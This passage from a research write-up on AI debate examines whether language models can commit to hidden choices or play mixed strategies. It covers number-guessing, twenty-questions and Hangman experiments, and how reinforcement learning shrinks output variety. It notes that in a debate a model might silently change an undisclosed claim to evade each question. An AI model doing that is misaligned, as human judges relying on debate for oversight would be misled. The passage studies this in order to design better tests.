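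q(1) + q(2) + … + q(10) = 1.

A model that plays the equivalent behavioral strategy without choosing a number gives each answer as often as a model that chose one in advance, so its sum is also one. A sum of one therefore doesn't show that the model chose a number, though a sum far from one shows that its answers don't match those of any honest player who had chosen in advance.

| Model | Sum of "yes" probabilities |
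|---|---|
| Eleven models, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, o1-mini, o4-mini and QwQ-32B | About 0 (0.045 at most) |
| o3-mini | 0.205 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.465 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.640 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.980 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 1.085 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.195 |

With 200 trials per number, sampling error in a sum near one is about 0.07 or less, so the sums for Llama 3.1 8B and this version of GPT-4o are consistent with one. But GPT-4o's sum was 2.18 with three numbers to choose from and 0.08 with twenty, so its value near one with ten numbers was probably a coincidence.

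The reasoning models (the o-series, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1) did no better overall. But every trial used the same short reply saying that the model had thought of a number, so the reasoning models had no earlier notes where they could have recorded one.

A model with a sum of zero answers no to any first guess. No honest player does this, but it is a valid pure strategy in a game that lets players answer as they like, and it may help the model because the opponent's first guess never succeeds. In a debate, a model that behaved this way could change an undisclosed claim to avoid each new question. Low sums are therefore more worrying as a sign of evasion than as a failure to randomize.

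### Contradictions within one dialogue

Huang and colleagues also looked for contradictions within a single game. They told GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to think of an object, then asked up to 250 questions comparing it with everyday things, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o mini contradicted itself in all 200 games, after about 41 questions on average. GPT-4o finished 13.5% of its games without a contradiction.

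These contradictions, unlike the regenerated replies, are mistakes that an opponent could see. Huang and colleagues attribute them mainly to the lack of a stable hidden choice. But when they told GPT-4o at every step which object it had chosen and gave it the correct rankings, it still contradicted itself in 72.5% of games. Much of the problem must therefore have another cause, perhaps how the model handles a long list of comparisons.

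*Multi-Turn Puzzles* (2025) uses a similar rule for twenty questions. The model loses as soon as an answer contradicts the ones before it, and it doesn't have to show that it chose a word at the start.

### Hangman with and without private notes

*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) is the closest follow-up with newer reasoning models. In its version of Hangman, the model picks a secret word and the player guesses letters. After four turns, Baldelli and colleagues copy the conversation into six branches. In one, they ask the model to reveal its word. In each of the other five, they ask whether a particular word is the secret. All five words fit the game so far, and one of them is the revealed word. The model passes if it says yes to that word and no to the other four.

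Four models, two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family and two from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, played 50 games each. The models passed 2% to 12% of the time when the program discarded their private reasoning after each turn, and 82% to 98% when it kept the reasoning. Making the models rewrite short private notes every turn worked nearly as well, with pass rates of 76% to 100%.

The low scores don't show that the models played badly, because a perfect behavioral strategy would also fail most of the time. Suppose five words remain and are equally likely. A model that draws afresh in each branch says yes to the revealed word with probability 1/5 and no to each of the others with probability 4/5. It passes with probability

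1/5 × (4/5)^4 ≈ 0.08.

Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that a model limited to the public conversation can't leave more than one secret possible and still answer consistently with a fixed secret. The proof assumes that the model's answers must depend on a true secret that the conversation doesn't determine. But a model could instead draw a word that fits the conversation at each turn and answer as if that word were the secret. All its answers in any single game would then fit at least one word. The result is therefore compatible with Kuhn's theorem, although private memory can still matter when the right probabilities are hard to compute.

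*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) tested a model with and without a secret choice written into its context. When the model was only told to secretly choose one of ten options, its later answers were spread across all ten. When its context contained a particular choice, it gave that choice about 99.9% of the probability. So a debater can probably stick to a simple hidden choice once that choice is in its private text, but these results don't show that it can follow a complicated plan equally well.

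### Does reinforcement learning remove the mixing?

The usual measure of how much a model randomizes is its policy entropy. At each token it is

−(sum over tokens of p × log p),

where p is the probability of the token, and researchers average this over many sampled responses. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) describes how entropy often drops rapidly when developers reward a model for answers that a program can check. This is known as entropy collapse. In one training run that *What Broke & Why* (2026) documents, a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) also warns that reinforcement learning can severely reduce the variety of a model's outputs.

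According to *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), training concentrates probability on fewer options mainly because it makes tokens more likely when they appear in responses that did better than expected. The paper proposes giving these tokens less weight in training.

But most of this evidence comes from tasks like mathematics, where a model loses nothing by always giving the same correct answer. In a game that requires mixing, a predictable model starts to lose once its opponent adapts. The red-teaming experiments in the last section fit this, since an attacker trained against a fixed defender relied on a single tactic much more than an attacker trained in self-play did.

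However, an adapting opponent may not be enough to keep the mix in place. In the rebuttal game, if the liar uses L1 with its equilibrium probability of 1/3, R1 and R2 both win 2/3 of the time, so the honest side's average update is zero whatever its own mix is. If R1 wins a few extra debates by luck, training makes it more common and doesn't correct this until the liar starts to use L2 more often.

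Average entropy is also a poor measure of whether a model mixes between arguments. The choice between R1 and R2 in the equilibrium mix has an entropy of about 0.64 nats, which adds only 0.0016 nats per token in a 400-token statement. A model with an average of 0.070 nats per token would have a total of 28 nats, easily enough to include the mix. But it could also reach that total by preparing R1 every time and varying only its wording.

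Some developers add a reward for entropy to slow the collapse. The reward favors equal probabilities, which are wrong in some games, such as the rebuttal game.

### What a direct test would measure

These tasks use letters, coins, numbers and secret words, not debates, and the models had no training in the games they played. A direct test would run a debate-trained model with the same temperature, role labels and memory as in actual use.

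Researchers would first need a debate in which mixing matters, such as one where both sides prepare their rebuttals in secret. They could have the judge assess every combination of arguments to estimate the payoffs, then calculate the equilibrium. They would then sample many debates from the same starting point and sort the statements by argument rather than by wording. If the equilibrium probability of an argument is 2/3, they would need about 340 debates to estimate the model's actual probability to within 5 percentage points.

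Researchers could measure exploitability with Buhl and colleagues' test, by training an opponent against the fixed debater and then scoring the opponent in new debates. The opponent should know the debater's prompt, because Foster's models looked balanced only when averaged over different prompts.

For debates with several turns, researchers would need to record whole sequences of arguments, because a model can choose arguments with the right frequencies at each turn and still combine them wrongly across turns. They could also compare two versions of the same debater, one that improvises and one that follows a secret plan in its private context, which a program drew at random from the equilibrium mix. If the improvising version is outcome-equivalent, each sequence of public arguments should be as common in one version as in the other, whatever the opponent does. Repeating the comparison with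 the private reasoning deleted between turns would show whether the debater needs that reasoning to play the mix.
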